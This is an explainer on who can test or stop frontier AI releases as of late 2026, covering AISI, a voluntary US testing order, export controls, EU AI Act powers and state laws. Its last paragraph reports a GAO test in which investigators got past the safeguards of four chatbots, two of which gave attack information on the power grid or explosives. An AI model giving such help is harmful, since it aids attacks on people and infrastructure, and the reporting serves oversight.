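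AISI has more money but no more power over releases. In late September, news reports said that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give it access to new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), an article in the trade publication ITPro. AISI did publish results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, so OpenAI did not shut it out permanently. But AISI still depends on developers' goodwill, so it could lose access when its findings would be least welcome.

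Testing under the US executive order of 2 June 2026 is also voluntary. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies develop a classified test of cyber capabilities, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before trusted partners receive the model. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House had completed the testing framework by early August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September.

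The Federation objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the models before the agencies make the final decision. As the Federation describes it, the order's classified test measures what a model can do, so a model could count as covered without anyone having decided how well its safeguards must resist jailbreaks.

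Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is not legally binding, and the administration has not said how it will monitor such promises, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*.

### Who can stop a release

| Authority | What it can do | Can it stop a release? |
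|---|---|---|
| CAISSI and AISI | Test models and safeguards by agreement | No |
| US order of 2 June | Ask for up to 30 days' early access | No, participation is voluntary |
| US export controls | Restrict who may use a model | Yes, as with Fable 5 in June |
| European Commission | Evaluate a model, then demand restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes, within the EU |
| California's law | Penalise a developer that breaks its own published framework | Not directly |

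The US government's voluntary system has been backed by compulsory power since June, when export controls took Fable 5 off the market. That month the administration also asked OpenAI to temporarily withhold GPT-5.6. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Unusually for a licensing scheme, developers can't look up the conditions for getting a licence.

The European Commission has clearer powers under the EU's AI Act. It can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to launch a model, so the Commission would normally act on one that people are already using.

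American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also passed one. OpenAI announced a separate Frontier Governance Framework that matches its practices to California's law and to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (OpenAI, 2026).

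According to ARI, no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. If a developer kept every promise in its framework, an auditor working under existing laws would have no legal ground for objecting that the promises were too weak. ARI finds the same gap in every proposal so far, including the blueprints for federal legislation that the three leading developers have published.

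Congress may return to the question in 2027. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in less than 12 hours each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Two of the chatbots gave information for an attack on the electrical grid, and two gave information for an attack with an explosive device. The office agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the products. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the work and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has called for legislation and promised an early hearing on AI risks to critical infrastructure.
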